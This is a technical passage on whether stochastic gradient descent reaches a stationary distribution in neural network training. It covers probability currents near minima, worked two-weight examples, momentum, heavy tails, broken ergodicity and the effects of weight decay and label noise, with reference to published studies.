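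Neither finding requires a current. The position of a weight in a shallow equilibrium well also stays correlated for a long time, and its autocorrelation is the same whether the recording runs forwards or backwards. Extra low-frequency power means that weights kept moving in the same direction for many epochs, which a slow drift would also produce. Drift is plausible here because the full gradient shrank by about a factor of three over the run. Chaudhari and Soatto also found no sharp spectral peak, which a regular orbit would produce.

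### The current around a minimum

Nobody can calculate j across the whole landscape of a real network, but near a minimum it has a simple formula. Let δ be the displacement of θ from the minimum. If the loss is quadratic there, the gradient is Hδ, and if D is constant, one step of SGD takes δ to (I − ηH)δ + ξ, where I is the identity matrix. In a stationary state, the covariance Σ must be the same before and after the step:

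Σ = (I − ηH)Σ(I − ηH) + 2D

The factor of 2 is there because D is half the covariance of the noise. Multiplying out and dividing by η gives HΣ + ΣH − ηHΣH = 2D/η. For small steps the third term is negligible, which leaves

HΣ + ΣH = 2D/η

Mandt and colleagues used the same equation, written with the gradient covariance G. It determines Σ completely when all the curvatures are positive.

The distribution is Gaussian, so its gradient is ∇P = −PΣ⁻¹δ. Substituting this into the formula for the probability current gives

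J = −P CΣ⁻¹δ, with C = ηHΣ − D

C is the circulation matrix. Using the covariance equation to replace D, we get

C = (η/2)(HΣ − ΣH)

Transposing this matrix swaps the two products, so C is antisymmetric (Cᵢⱼ = −Cⱼᵢ) and its diagonal is zero. Each off-diagonal entry measures rotation in the plane of two parameters. Near a minimum, Chaudhari and Soatto's flow j is −CΣ⁻¹δ, which always has zero divergence, so their assumption adds no restriction there.

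The formulas are simpler in coordinates that follow the axes of the Hessian. If hᵢ is the curvature along axis i, then

Σᵢⱼ = 2Dᵢⱼ / [η(hᵢ + hⱼ)] and Cᵢⱼ = Dᵢⱼ(hᵢ − hⱼ)/(hᵢ + hⱼ)

The current circulates between two eigenvectors of the Hessian H only if the noise along them is correlated and their curvatures differ. It is therefore zero everywhere exactly when H and D commute, which means that they share a set of eigenvectors. The eigenvalues of D don't determine whether this holds, because they don't depend on the directions of its eigenvectors. The low rank that Chaudhari and Soatto measured is therefore compatible with zero current, if the eigenvectors of D are also eigenvectors of H.

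The commutation test does not require small steps. Itin proved that discrete SGD on a quadratic loss with constant Gaussian noise is reversible if and only if the curvature and noise matrices commute. He derived the result for networks made of several scale-invariant groups of weights, where both matrices must first be rescaled by each group's effective step size. For example, two coupled groups of one weight each, with different step sizes and uncorrelated noise, are reversible only if the product of step size and noise variance is the same for both.

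Finite steps change the size and shape of the fluctuations because they restore the term ηHΣH, which continuous-time theory drops. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solved the discrete problem exactly and found that the fluctuations can be much larger than that theory predicts.

The Gaussian assumption matters more for reversibility. Suppose a single weight receives rare large kicks to the right and drifts slowly back to the left. In reverse, it would drift slowly to the right and jump suddenly to the left, so the process is irreversible even though one weight has no plane in which to rotate. The matrix C does not capture this kind of irreversibility, which is probably less important with large minibatches. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics*,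 found that gradient noise became more nearly Gaussian as the minibatch grew, and they attributed the heavy tails in earlier reports to minibatches that were too small.

### Two weights

The effect is easiest to see with two weights. Take a loss with curvature 1 along the first weight and 3 along the second, and noise that is equally strong in both but positively correlated:

H = [[1, 0], [0, 3]] and D/η = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

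The formulas for Σᵢⱼ and Cᵢⱼ give

Σ = [[1, 0.25], [0.25, 1/3]] and C/η = [[0, −0.25], [0.25, 0]]

As a check, HΣ is [[1, 0.25], [0.75, 1]]. Adding its transpose gives [[2, 1], [1, 2]], which is 2D/η, and subtracting D/η from HΣ leaves C/η.

The variances, 1 and 1/3, are exactly those of the Gibbs distribution at temperature 1. The departure from equilibrium appears only in the correlation between the weights and in the flow, so someone who recorded each weight separately would miss it. The flow is η times (−0.23, −0.31) at the point (1, 0) and η times (0.92, 0.23) at (0, 1), so probability moves clockwise.

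The flow takes about 13/η steps to circle the minimum, or 1,300 steps at η = 0.01, while the two weights lose correlation with their earlier positions in about 100 and 33 steps. Noise therefore randomizes a run's position many times before it can complete a circuit, so the run looks like ordinary jitter with a slight clockwise bias.

More correlated noise would have little effect on this. In any two-weight problem of this kind, the flow rotates by at most η√(h₁h₂) radians per step, the geometric mean of the two weights' relaxation rates. One full circuit therefore takes at least 2π times the corresponding relaxation time. The average path back to the minimum also does not oscillate when the steps are small, because each coordinate decays along its own axis of the Hessian. For plain SGD near a minimum, a current does not appear as an orbit, and a search for loops in a single trajectory is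 unlikely to find one.

A better way to detect the current is to add up the area that the trajectory sweeps out around the minimum, counting anticlockwise motion as positive and clockwise as negative. Adhikari and colleagues use the fact that the average area swept per step in the plane of weights i and j is Cᵢⱼ, which is −0.0025 in the example at η = 0.01. Over 1,000 steps, the average total is −2.5 with a standard deviation of about 2, so the sign could easily come out wrong. Over 100,000 steps, the average is −250 with a standard deviation of about 20, so the sign is clear. Detecting a small bias this way requires a long run and a stationary state.

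### Uneven noise without a current

The same loss with three other kinds of noise shows how little unevenness alone implies.

| Noise, D/η | Stationary covariance Σ | C₁₂/η | Gibbs distribution for L? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | diag(1, 1/3) | 0 | Yes |
| H = diag(1, 3) | diag(1, 1) | 0 | No, it is round |
| H² = diag(1, 9) | diag(1, 3) | 0 | No, it is wider in the steep direction |
| [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] | [[1, 0.25], [0.25, 1/3]] | −0.25 | No |

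When D is proportional to H or H², the Einstein relation fails for the loss L, but the current j is still zero. Chaudhari and Soatto were therefore wrong to say that j is nonzero whenever the noise is anisotropic.

Whether the Einstein relation holds depends on how we write the drift. We usually write it as the learning rate times the gradient of L. If H and D commute, we can also write it as D times the gradient of a different quadratic function, and the Einstein relation holds for D and that function. The system is then in equilibrium with respect to that function, not the training loss. If H and D do not commute, no quadratic function satisfies the relation.

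Adhikari and colleagues built a case of this kind, which they call the earthquake model. Each step uses the exact gradient of L, evaluated at a point displaced from θ by a random Gaussian vector of size ζ. Near a minimum, the displacement adds noise proportional to H, so D is η²ζ²H²/2 and Σ is (ηζ²/2)H. They trained a small regression network this way with ζ = 10⁻⁴. Its parameters spread furthest along the steep directions of the loss and least along the flat ones, and there was no current.

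Feng and Tu had earlier found the same pattern in networks trained with ordinary SGD and named it the inverse variance–flatness relation. An equilibrium system with the loss as its energy would instead spread furthest where the loss is flattest. The pattern is therefore good evidence against the Gibbs distribution for L, though the earthquake model shows that it is not evidence for a current.

This matters in practice because gradient noise in trained networks is often roughly aligned with the Hessian. In linear regression, for example, the gradient from one example is its error times its input vector x, up to a sign. If the size of the errors is unrelated to the inputs, the covariance of these gradients at the minimum is the error variance times the average of xxᵀ, and that average is the Hessian. Jastrzębski and colleagues relied on such alignment in their derivation, and Wu and colleagues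 also concluded that the distribution near a minimum resembles that of an isotropic quadratic potential instead of the Gibbs distribution.

The current is zero when the alignment is exact, and its size otherwise depends on how far the alignment fails. For each pair of Hessian axes, this can be measured by the noise correlation Dᵢⱼ multiplied by (hᵢ − hⱼ)/(hᵢ + hⱼ), where hᵢ and hⱼ are the curvatures along the two axes. The multiplier is close to 0 when the curvatures are similar and close to 1 in size when one direction is steep and the other nearly flat, so the currents to look for are those between steep and flat directions. Measurements restricted to the few steepest directions, which are the easiest to compute, would miss them.

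### Circulation in two small networks

Adhikari and colleagues tested the formulas for Σ and C on two networks small enough to follow in full. They fit the first, which had two hidden units and seven parameters, to 200 noisy points on a bell-shaped curve. They included a penalty on large weights, and the loss had a unique minimum. They trained with minibatches of 10 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, which was effectively larger because they had scaled up the loss.

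The second was a linear classifier for MNIST handwritten digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, with 49 inputs, 10 outputs and 490 weights. Training used 60,000 images, a squared-error loss, minibatches of 100, a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a small weight penalty. The loss is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the main assumptions left to test are constant noise and small steps.

For each network, they calculated H and D at the minimum and derived Σ and C from them. They then simulated between 10 and 100 million steps of SGD, measuring the covariance directly from the recorded parameters and the circulation from the area that trajectories swept out in each pair of directions. The comparison covered 28 distinct covariances for the regression network and 120,295 for the classifier. Theory and simulation agreed closely on both Σ and C in both networks. The agreement also held when SGD shuffled the data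 instead of drawing each minibatch afresh, although the fluctuations were then far smaller.

For the regression network, they also plotted the distribution over one output weight and the output bias. Its contours differed from those of the loss, and the calculated current clearly rotated. The contours alone would not have settled the question, since the earthquake model's contours also differed from those of the loss. The measured swept area is stronger evidence because it uses only the recorded path, so it would have exposed an error in the theory's account of the noise.

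These are the clearest demonstrations that ordinary SGD can reach a steady state with currents. They are also favourable cases, because both networks were small, each had a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, and the runs lasted far longer than the weights took to settle. Adhikari and colleagues then tested fluctuation theorems on the same trajectories.

### When detailed balance returns

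A single linear layer is the simplest network in which researchers can follow the current as the amount of data changes. Gross, Raulf and Räth (2024), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, studied one with d Gaussian inputs. They generated the targets from a second linear network with fixed random weights and added independent Gaussian errors. The key quantity is M/d, the number of training examples per input.

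If M is smaller than d, the network can fit every target exactly, so the noise, the fluctuations and the current all vanish at the solution. If M is slightly larger than d, the network cannot fit every target, but it still adjusts to the errors in particular examples. The remaining errors then depend on where the examples lie, and the noise is not aligned with the Hessian H. The current matrix is largest here. As M/d grows further, the fit depends less on any one example, the noise becomes proportional to H, and the current fades.

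Gross and colleagues compared the theory with SGD for d = 100, at a learning rate of 0.1 with minibatches of 10. From 1.05 to 10 examples per input, the formula with a current reproduced the simulated covariances well. A formula that assumed detailed balance was clearly wrong near one example per input. It was a reasonable approximation from about two upwards, although the fluctuations were nearly equal in all directions only from about 100.

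The amount of data doesn't by itself determine whether there is a current. In the model of Gross and colleagues, detailed balance returns with enough data because the errors are independent of the inputs. A linear digit classifier, such as the one Adhikari and colleagues trained with more than 1,200 examples per input, makes larger errors on some shapes than on others, and more data doesn't remove this dependence. A current can therefore survive in the limit of infinite data if the model cannot represent the relationship it is learning.

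As large networks improve, their errors depend less on the input, which should bring H and D closer to alignment, and a perfect fit would leave no noise. But weight decay usually prevents a perfect fit, and results for a single linear layer may not hold for nonlinear networks. Gross and colleagues found that a single linear layer did not show the inverse variance–flatness relation but two linear layers did, because the two layers' weights affect each other's noise.

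### Minibatch size and the strength of the current

Chaudhari and Soatto argued that small minibatches and high learning rates drive SGD further from equilibrium. They noted that these settings tend to help networks do well on new data, and suggested that currents may be part of the reason. Their formula does shift the distribution's peaks away from the minima of the loss, in proportion to η/m, provided the noise varies with the weights.

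Near a minimum, however, doubling the minibatch size m does not slow the circulation when m is a small part of the data. Doubling m halves D, and so halves both Σ and C. These changes cancel in the flow velocity, −CΣ⁻¹δ, so the distribution of parameters shrinks but rotates just as fast. By this measure, larger minibatches do not bring plain SGD nearer to equilibrium, and the association between small minibatches and good performance is not evidence that circulation helps.

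The result is different if the algorithm adds its own isotropic noise, as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) does to sample from a Bayesian posterior. The added noise contributes nothing to C, and the minibatch contribution still falls as 1/m. But Σ now approaches a fixed size as m grows, so the rotation slows.

*Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics* (2025) reports that larger minibatches steadily reduced the estimated irreversibility of SGLD until it became negligible. The paper attributes the irreversibility to noise that varies with the state. Such variation does not always produce a current, as Leen and Moody's one-weight predictor showed.

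### Rotation in position and velocity

Most practical training uses momentum, where each step carries over a fraction β of the previous one, often 0.9. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, by Kunin and colleagues, therefore describes a network by both its position θ and its velocity v, which together make up phase space. In this approximation, the network moves like a mass on a spring in a viscous fluid. The mass is η(1 + β)/2, the friction is 1 − β, and each axis of the Hessian acts as a separate spring.

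They resumed training a ResNet-18 image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tracked its motion along the 30 steepest axes of the Hessian. They plotted position against velocity for the steepest axis and for the thirtieth, whose curvature was about one-sixth as large. Both plots showed noisy clockwise rotation, but at different frequencies, which a Fourier transform of each trajectory confirmed.

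This is much better evidence of oscillation than Chaudhari and Soatto's low-frequency power, and it comes from a realistic network. It also fits the mechanics, because at the default settings for their experiments, η = 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.9, their damping formula implies that a direction oscillates instead of simply relaxing if its curvature exceeds about 26.

Kunin and colleagues used the result to dispute the claim that SGD follows limit cycles. Each axis rotates at its own rate, and a path in the combined space closes only if the ratios between the rates are all rational. In practice, a Hessian has many unrelated curvatures, so they expect the flow to wind over its surface without ever closing.

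Kunin and colleagues describe the rotation as broken detailed balance, and by their definition it is, since the current in phase space is not zero. But a pendulum in thermal equilibrium with warm air also rotates in the plane of position and velocity. Playing a film of the pendulum backwards reverses its velocity, so physicists reverse all velocities before they compare a motion with its reverse. Under this rule, the equilibrium pendulum is reversible. The rotation that Kunin and colleagues saw may simply result from momentum.

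Their theory supports this reading. To obtain explicit formulas, they assumed that the gradient noise is proportional to H. Each axis is then an independent oscillator with its own temperature, reversible once we flip the velocities. The assumption also implies that, with little weight decay, the positions should spread equally along all axes with nonzero curvature. In the plane of the steepest and thirtieth axes, the path of the ResNet looked equally wide in both directions, although the loss was six times as steep in one. For these directions, the experiment is therefore evidence that noise and curvature are aligned, and hence that positions circulate little.

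The comparison was only visual, was limited to one plane, and did not cover the flatter directions, where alignment might fail. The same researchers also found that, in the full parameter space, the networks kept moving away from their starting point as training continued.

### A test that uses positions alone

A test on large networks has to avoid mistaking the effect of momentum for irreversibility. Itin proposed one that needs only pairs of consecutive positions, θ and θ′. It compares the Hessian at the two ends of a step, along the direction of the step:

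A = (θ′ − θ)ᵀ[H(θ′) − H(θ)](θ′ − θ)

Swapping the two positions changes the sign of the bracket but not of the product of the two displacements, so A changes sign. If every pair of positions were equally likely in either order, the average of A would be zero. It would also be zero for a pendulum in equilibrium, because A does not depend on velocity. A nonzero average means that steps tend to go in one direction, either from higher to lower curvature or from lower to higher, more often or more strongly than in the other.

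He measured the quantities needed for this test in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, using averaged past gradients and independently drawn minibatches. The runs were asymmetric in time over the periods he observed. In networks with smooth activation functions, the curvature along a step was on average lower after the step than before it.

On an exactly quadratic loss, the swept area detects circulation but A does not. H is the same everywhere on such a loss, so A is always zero, even when the circulation is strong. Nonzero values of A come from changes in curvature, which the theory around a single minimum leaves out.

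Itin did not assume that his runs had become fully stationary. A network still moving slowly towards flatter regions would also have a nonzero average, so time asymmetry over a finite period does not by itself establish a steady current. Distinguishing the two would require a much longer run in which the average stays constant in later stretches and the distribution of the weights no longer changes.

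Calculations beyond one quadratic minimum are also scarce. According to Huang and Deng, most rigorous work on these steady states still uses the continuous-time approximation. They note one exception, for diagonal linear networks, where researchers recently derived exact stationary distributions that keep the full dependence of the noise on the weights. In some of these solutions, a run does not explore all the states available to it, so no single distribution describes every run.

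## The view that training does not settle into one distribution

The equilibrium view and the view with circulating currents both assume that SGD has one stationary distribution and that training lasts long enough to reach it. Mathematicians have proved this for some losses, but neural networks often don't meet the conditions of the proofs. Depending on which condition fails, a run may stop moving, depend permanently on its starting point, fluctuate with infinite variance, or drift for longer than anyone trains.

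### What the theorems guarantee

The strongest result covers strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least some amount μ > 0 in every direction. For these losses, Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017) proved in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* that SGD with independent minibatches has exactly one stationary distribution if every minibatch loss is convex with curvature at most K and the learning rate η is below 2/K.

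The proof compares two runs that start at different points and use the same minibatches. Each step multiplies the average squared distance between the runs by at most 1 − 2μη(1 − ηK/2). With μ = 1, K = 10 and η = 0.01, this factor is 0.981, so 1,000 steps shrink the average squared distance by a factor of at least about 200 million. Runs from all starting points therefore converge exponentially to the same distribution. The proof does not require Gaussian noise or the SDE. It does not determine whether the distribution carries a current, and the two-weight example with the clockwise flow satisfies all the proof's conditions.

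Neural networks rarely have convex losses. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, allowed several minima and used large-deviation theory, which estimates the probabilities of rare events such as a long climb against the gradient. They assign every path through parameter space a number called its action. The action is zero for a path that follows the gradient downhill, and it grows as the path departs from that course, faster where the noise is weaker. SGD follows a given path with a probability of about exp(−action/η), where η is the learning rate. The lowest-action paths between minima determine an energy E for each minimum, and when η is small, any stationary distribution gives the minimum a probability roughly proportional to exp(−E/η).

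This has the form of a Gibbs distribution at temperature η, but E need not be proportional to the loss. It is proportional when the noise is isotropic and Gaussian with constant strength, which gives the equilibrium result. With other noise, the most likely minimum can be a shallow one. Suppose a loss along a line has two minima, A and B, and the barrier between them rises 0.03 above A and 0.02 above B. If the gradient noise has variance 4 around A and 1 around B, E rises by 2 × 0.03/4 = 0.015 from A to the top of the barrier and by 2 × 0.02/1 = 0.04 from B. At η = 0.005, B is about exp(0.025/0.005) ≈ 150 times as likely as A, although A is deeper.

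The theorem holds for small η, but the smaller η is, the longer a run takes to reach the long-run distribution. A run leaves B after roughly exp(0.04/η) attempts, each lasting about 1/η steps. This is about 3,000 attempts at η = 0.005 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ at η = 0.001. On any realistic timescale, a run at η = 0.001 stays in whichever basin it entered first.

Azizian and colleagues also assume that the noise acts in every direction at every point. Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025), in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?*, point out that this assumption usually fails. With M training examples, the differences between each example's gradient and the mean gradient add up to zero, so they span at most M − 1 directions. A network with more parameters than training examples therefore always has directions without noise.

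Barbieri and colleagues proved that the SDE with such noise has at least one stationary distribution if the noise is bounded and varies smoothly enough and the loss grows at least quadratically far from the origin. They first added a little isotropic noise, which guarantees a unique stationary distribution, and then let that added noise shrink to zero. The resulting distributions cannot escape to infinity, so some sequence of them converges to a stationary distribution of the original equation, though it may not be the only one.

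Convergence is harder to prove. With the added isotropic noise, runs converge exponentially, but the constant in the bound grows without limit as that noise goes to zero. Without the added noise, Barbieri and colleagues could prove convergence only for a quadratic loss with constant noise, and they know of no proof for other losses when some directions have no noise.

In the quadratic case, noise can spread the weights in directions in which it does not act directly. Suppose the noise always pushes two weights by equal amounts, so it acts only along the diagonal. If the loss has curvature 1 along the first weight and 3 along the second, the weights return to the minimum at different speeds, and the runs spread over the whole plane. If both curvatures are 1, the runs shrink onto the diagonal and stay there. In both cases, the final distribution does not depend on where the runs started, because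 the curvature is positive. In a direction with neither noise nor curvature, a weight would keep its initial value.

### Where the noise dies out

SGD stops at any point that fits every training example, because the noise vanishes there, but it can approach such a point erratically. Suppose a single weight θ has two training examples, with losses ½θ² and (5/2)θ², so that θ = 0 fits both exactly. With minibatches of one example and η = 0.5, each step multiplies θ by 0.5 or −1.5 with equal probability.

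The average multiplier is −0.5, so the average of θ over many runs halves in size at each step. The average of θ² grows by 25% a step, since (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 1.25. A typical run still converges to zero, so the stationary distribution is a single point even though the variance across runs grows without limit. Over many steps, a typical run draws the multipliers 0.5 and −1.5 about equally often, and one of each multiplies |θ| by 0.75. After 100 steps, a typical run that started at θ = 1 has |θ| ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷, while the average of θ² over all possible runs is about 5 × 10⁹. A few runs that draw −1.5 much more often than 0.5 account for almost all of that average.

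In a network with more parameters than examples, the exact solutions usually form a surface, and SGD can stop at any point on it. Each point then has its own stationary distribution, and any mixture of these is also stationary. Where a run ends depends on its starting point and on the minibatches it drew.

SGD cannot escape such a surface, and it escapes a nearly exact solution very slowly. Azizian and colleagues analysed a model in which the noise variance is proportional to the loss, as other researchers had measured in deep networks. The barrier to leaving a minimum then depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the loss at the edge of the basin and the loss at the bottom, so it becomes infinite as the loss at the bottom approaches zero. Barbieri and colleagues' upper bound on the escape time also fails in this limit, because it requires noise of some minimum strength in at least one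 direction throughout the basin.

Deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in succession, also come to rest. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) trained such networks to reproduce a fixed target matrix. Starting from small weights, a network learns the target's components one at a time, strongest first, and lingers near a saddle point before each. Assuming that the layers stay balanced and aligned with the target, Corlouer and colleagues reduced the SDE to a separate equation for each component. The noise along a component peaks before the network has fully learned it, then falls to zero. Each component's stationary distribution is a single point, the same one that noiseless descent reaches. Their experiments agreed qualitatively even without the two assumptions.

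### An exact solution with more than one answer

Flat directions also arise from symmetry. Suppose a network predicts y as uwx, where x is the input and u and w are two weights. Doubling u and halving w leaves the prediction unchanged, so the best solutions form a curve that extends to infinity. No Gibbs distribution exists for this loss, because the total probability along the curve would be infinite. Isotropic noise would make the weights spread along the curve forever.

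SGD noise acts differently. Let g be the slope of the minibatch loss with respect to the product uw. One step takes u to u − ηgw and w to w − ηgu. When we square the two new weights and subtract, the cross terms cancel, leaving

u′² − w′² = (1 − η²g²)(u² − w²)

Each step with a nonzero slope brings the weights closer to |u| = |w|, unless the step is very large. For example, with u = 2, w = 0.5, η = 0.1 and g = 1, one step reduces u² − w² by 1%, from 3.75 to 3.7125.

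*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025) derives a general form of this rule from the SDE and names it the law of balance. In the paper's simulation of the two-weight network, SGD had settled on balanced solutions after 500 steps, while gradient descent with added Gaussian noise was still spreading. So a flat direction alone does not make SGD wander. But if the network fits every example exactly, g goes to zero and the balancing stops, possibly before u² and w² are equal.

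Ziyin and colleagues used the law to solve a larger model, with prediction vx, where v = u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + … is a sum over any number of weight pairs, and loss (vx − y)². They call it similar to a diagonal linear network, a standard simplified model of deep learning. Let the inputs be Gaussian with variance 1 and the targets be y = kx plus noise of variance σ², with k > 0. Write τ = η/m for the ratio of learning rate to minibatch size, and a = 2k² + σ² for the variance of the product xy. For v > 0 their stationary density becomes

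p(v) ∝ v^(k/(2aτ) − 3/2) × [σ² + 2(v − k)²]^(−1 − k/(4aτ)) × exp(−(σ/(2√2aτ)) arctan(√2(v − k)/σ))

For small τ, the distribution has a narrow peak near v = k, where the loss is lowest. As τ rises, the peak widens and probability builds up near v = 0. At τ = k/a, the first factor becomes so steep at zero that the distribution's integral there is infinite. Above that value, no spread-out distribution exists, and every run collapses to v = 0, where the network has learned nothing. Ziyin and colleagues call this change a phase transition. With k = 0.1 and σ = 1, the critical τ is 0.098, which corresponds to a learning rate of about 0.1 for minibatches of one example.

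The collapse has the same cause as the convergence in the one-weight example. Once the pairs are balanced, each step near v = 0 multiplies v by a random factor. For small steps, the logarithm of v changes on average by 4η(k − τa) per step, which is negative above the critical τ. The average of v itself still grows there, because a few runs with large v dominate it.

Below the critical τ, the stationary distribution exists but isn't unique. If all the weights are zero, every gradient is zero, and the weights stay at zero. The general stationary distribution is therefore a mixture, with probability z of following p(v) and probability 1 − z of being at v = 0, where z can be any number from 0 to 1. With one weight pair, runs that start at u = w ≠ 0 follow p(v), but runs that start at u = −w drift to zero and never leave. Physicists call this broken ergodicity, meaning that a single run, however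 long, does not visit all the states that other runs occupy.

The starting weights have another lasting effect. When several pairs are balanced with uᵢ = wᵢ, each step multiplies all their weights by the same factor, 1 − ηg, so a pair that contributes 90% of v at the start still contributes 90% after a billion steps. This effect disappears in networks with more layers, where Ziyin and colleagues found that the contributions of the surviving groups of weights become equal. Once the model is balanced, v moves along a line, so there is no current. A stationary distribution can therefore satisfy detailed balance without being the only one.

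The solution is exact for the SDE, including the full dependence of the noise on the weights, but the SDE only approximates SGD. The approximation is reasonable when the signal k is weak, because the critical learning rate is then small. With k = σ = 1, the predicted transition is at η = m/3, a step too large for the SDE to be reliable. The fixed point at zero and the memory of each pair's share follow directly from the SGD update, so they don't depend on the SDE.

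### Heavy tails

Heavy tails are a different failure. A unique stationary distribution exists, but its variance is infinite. To get them, we can take the one-weight example and add a small independent random number, with mean zero and variance s², at each step:

θ′ = Aθ + ξ, with A = 0.5 or −1.5

Typical runs can no longer settle at zero, but the multipliers still pull them back toward it, so a stationary distribution exists. If its variance V were finite, one step would change it to 1.25V + s², which is larger than V, so the distribution would not be stationary. The variance must therefore be infinite, even though gradient descent on the full loss would converge smoothly at this learning rate.

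For recursions of this kind, the probability that |θ| exceeds a large value x falls as x^−α, where α is the power for which the average of |A|^α equals 1. The average of |A| here is (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1, so α = 1. This means that exceeding a large value ten times as big is only ten times as rare, and even the average of |θ| is infinite. But the Gaussian covariance equation gives a finite variance of s²/3, because it replaces the random curvature with its average of 3.

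The table shows how the same two examples behave at other learning rates.

| Learning rate η | Two multipliers | Average multiplier | Stationary variance | Power α of the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.8, 0 | 0.4 | 1.5s² | No power law |
| 0.40 | 0.6, −1 | −0.2 | 3.1s² | No power law |
| 0.45 | 0.55, −1.25 | −0.35 | 14.8s² | 2.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.5, −1.5 | −0.5 | Infinite | 1 |
| 1.00 | 0, −4 | −2 | Infinite | 0.5 |

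The power law begins just above η = 0.4, the limit 2/K in the theorem of Dieuleveut and colleagues, with K = 5 because that is the largest curvature. At η = 1, full-batch gradient descent diverges, but SGD still has a stationary distribution because half of its steps return θ to near zero.

The random numbers in this example can be small and bounded, so the parameters can have heavy tails even when the gradient noise does not. Azizian and colleagues cite several proofs that SGD has heavy-tailed long-run distributions under general conditions. These proofs describe the distribution only far from the origin and don't show which minima are more probable. Researchers who disagree about heavy-tailed gradients disagree partly about whether large jumps come from the noise itself or from random multipliers. Huang and Deng propose a third explanation for language models, that the heavy tails come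 from the very uneven frequencies of words in text.

The tail also depends on the network. In the one-weight linear model of Ziyin and colleagues, the learning rate and batch size determine how fast the tail falls. With two weights per pair, the density of v falls as v^(−7/2) at any learning rate, so its variance is always finite. Random multipliers therefore produce heavy tails in both models, but only the first can have infinite variance. How often this happens in large networks is an empirical question.

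### Motion after the loss has levelled off

The most direct evidence from large networks is that their weights keep moving. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin and colleagues resumed training five standard image classifiers, already trained on ImageNet, for ten more epochs. The length of each step stayed nearly constant, even in networks without normalisation layers. The squared distance from the starting point kept growing, roughly in proportion to k^c after k steps, with c fitted separately for each network. Ordinary Brownian motion has c = 1, and other values mean anomalous diffusion.

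Other researchers have found that the distance from the initial weights grows differently. Kunin and colleagues report that one group found it grows only as log k early in training when the network starts untrained, and that another found the exponent changes during training. Corlouer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hennick and De Baerdemacker that models subdiffusion, where the distance grows more slowly than in Brownian motion. A single exponent is therefore unlikely to describe a whole run.

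Continuing growth in the distance between earlier and later weights also does not prove that there is no stationary distribution. When plain SGD is already stationary around a minimum, a direction with curvature h and variance V contributes 2V(1 − exp(−ηhk)) to the average squared distance between weights k steps apart. This contribution grows until k reaches about 1/(ηh) and then levels off. If each tenfold fall in curvature brings about three times as many directions, all with similar variance, the total grows approximately as √k until the flattest direction levels off. A stationary process can therefore look like anomalous diffusion for a very long time.

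The timescales make this explanation plausible for the ImageNet networks. Kunin and colleagues' default settings are η = 10⁻⁴ and momentum 0.9, which give an effective learning rate of 10⁻³. At that rate, the weights take about 100,000 steps to relax along a direction with curvature 0.01, while ten epochs of ImageNet amount to about 50,000 steps with minibatches of 256. The experiment is good evidence that the weights had not settled by its end, but it can't distinguish endless spreading from slow relaxation. That would require runs longer than the relaxation time of the flattest directions, to see whether the distance levels off or keeps growing.

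### What weight decay and label noise restore

Defenders of a stationary distribution reply that practical training includes ingredients that these examples leave out, most commonly weight decay. A penalty of λ|θ|²/2 adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so flat directions are no longer flat. It also usually prevents an exact fit, so the noise persists. Linear regression with weight decay is strongly convex, so the theorem of Dieuleveut and colleagues applies to it.

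However, weight decay acts slowly, over about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is ten million steps for an effective learning rate η of 10⁻³ and a common λ of 10⁻⁴. It also does not always restore a unique stationary distribution. In the model of Ziyin and colleagues, weights at zero stay there with or without weight decay, and weight decay makes collapse easier by lowering the critical τ.

Label noise, meaning random changes to the training targets that are redrawn at each step, prevents SGD from stopping at an exact solution because it keeps the gradients nonzero even where the network fits the original labels perfectly. Huang and Deng distinguish this from labels that are corrupted once and then kept fixed, which a large network can memorise. When Corlouer and colleagues added label noise to their deep linear networks, the point-like distribution for each component became approximately a Gibbs distribution.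 They derived this distribution by assuming detailed balance for each component separately, so the result does not cover currents between components.

Label noise cannot move a network away from zero weights, because the gradient is proportional to the weights and so vanishes there whatever the label. Noise added directly to the weights can, which is why Barbieri and colleagues could prove convergence after adding it. But this noise also spreads the weights along the rescaling curves, so a stationary distribution requires weight decay or a similar restraint as well.

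### Fast equilibrium and slow drift

The two sides can be reconciled if the weights settle quickly in some directions and keep moving in others. Huang and Deng describe this for label noise near a surface of exact solutions, where the weights fluctuate rapidly perpendicular to the surface, like a particle on a spring, and drift slowly along it towards places that depend on the curvature.

The loss ½h(s)x² shows how the drift arises. Here x is the distance from the valley floor, s is the position along it, and the steepness h changes with s. Label noise of variance 1, with minibatches of one example, gives the gradient along x a variance of h, so x settles to a variance of η/2 at every s. Because x is never exactly zero, the loss has an average slope of ½h′(s) × η/2 along the valley, and s moves towards smaller h by η²h′(s)/4 per step. For η = 0.01 and h = h′ = 1, the effect of x's starting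 value decays in about 100 steps, while s takes about 40,000 steps to move by one unit.

Over 1,000 steps, x has an almost perfect Gaussian distribution and s barely changes, so any measurement of the short-range fluctuations would look stationary. Over 100,000 steps, the network moves to a different part of the valley. Relations that hold in a stationary state can therefore hold approximately for the fast motion even though the whole distribution is not stationary.

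Li, Lyu and Arora proposed a related idea, called fast equilibrium, for networks with normalisation layers and weight decay. They conjectured that the function such a network computes reaches an equilibrium distribution after about 1/(ηλ) steps, although the weights would need exponentially longer to explore the whole landscape. If the conjecture holds, two runs can have the same distribution of predictions while their weights remain in different regions, so whether training has settled depends on whether the question is about the weights or the predictions.

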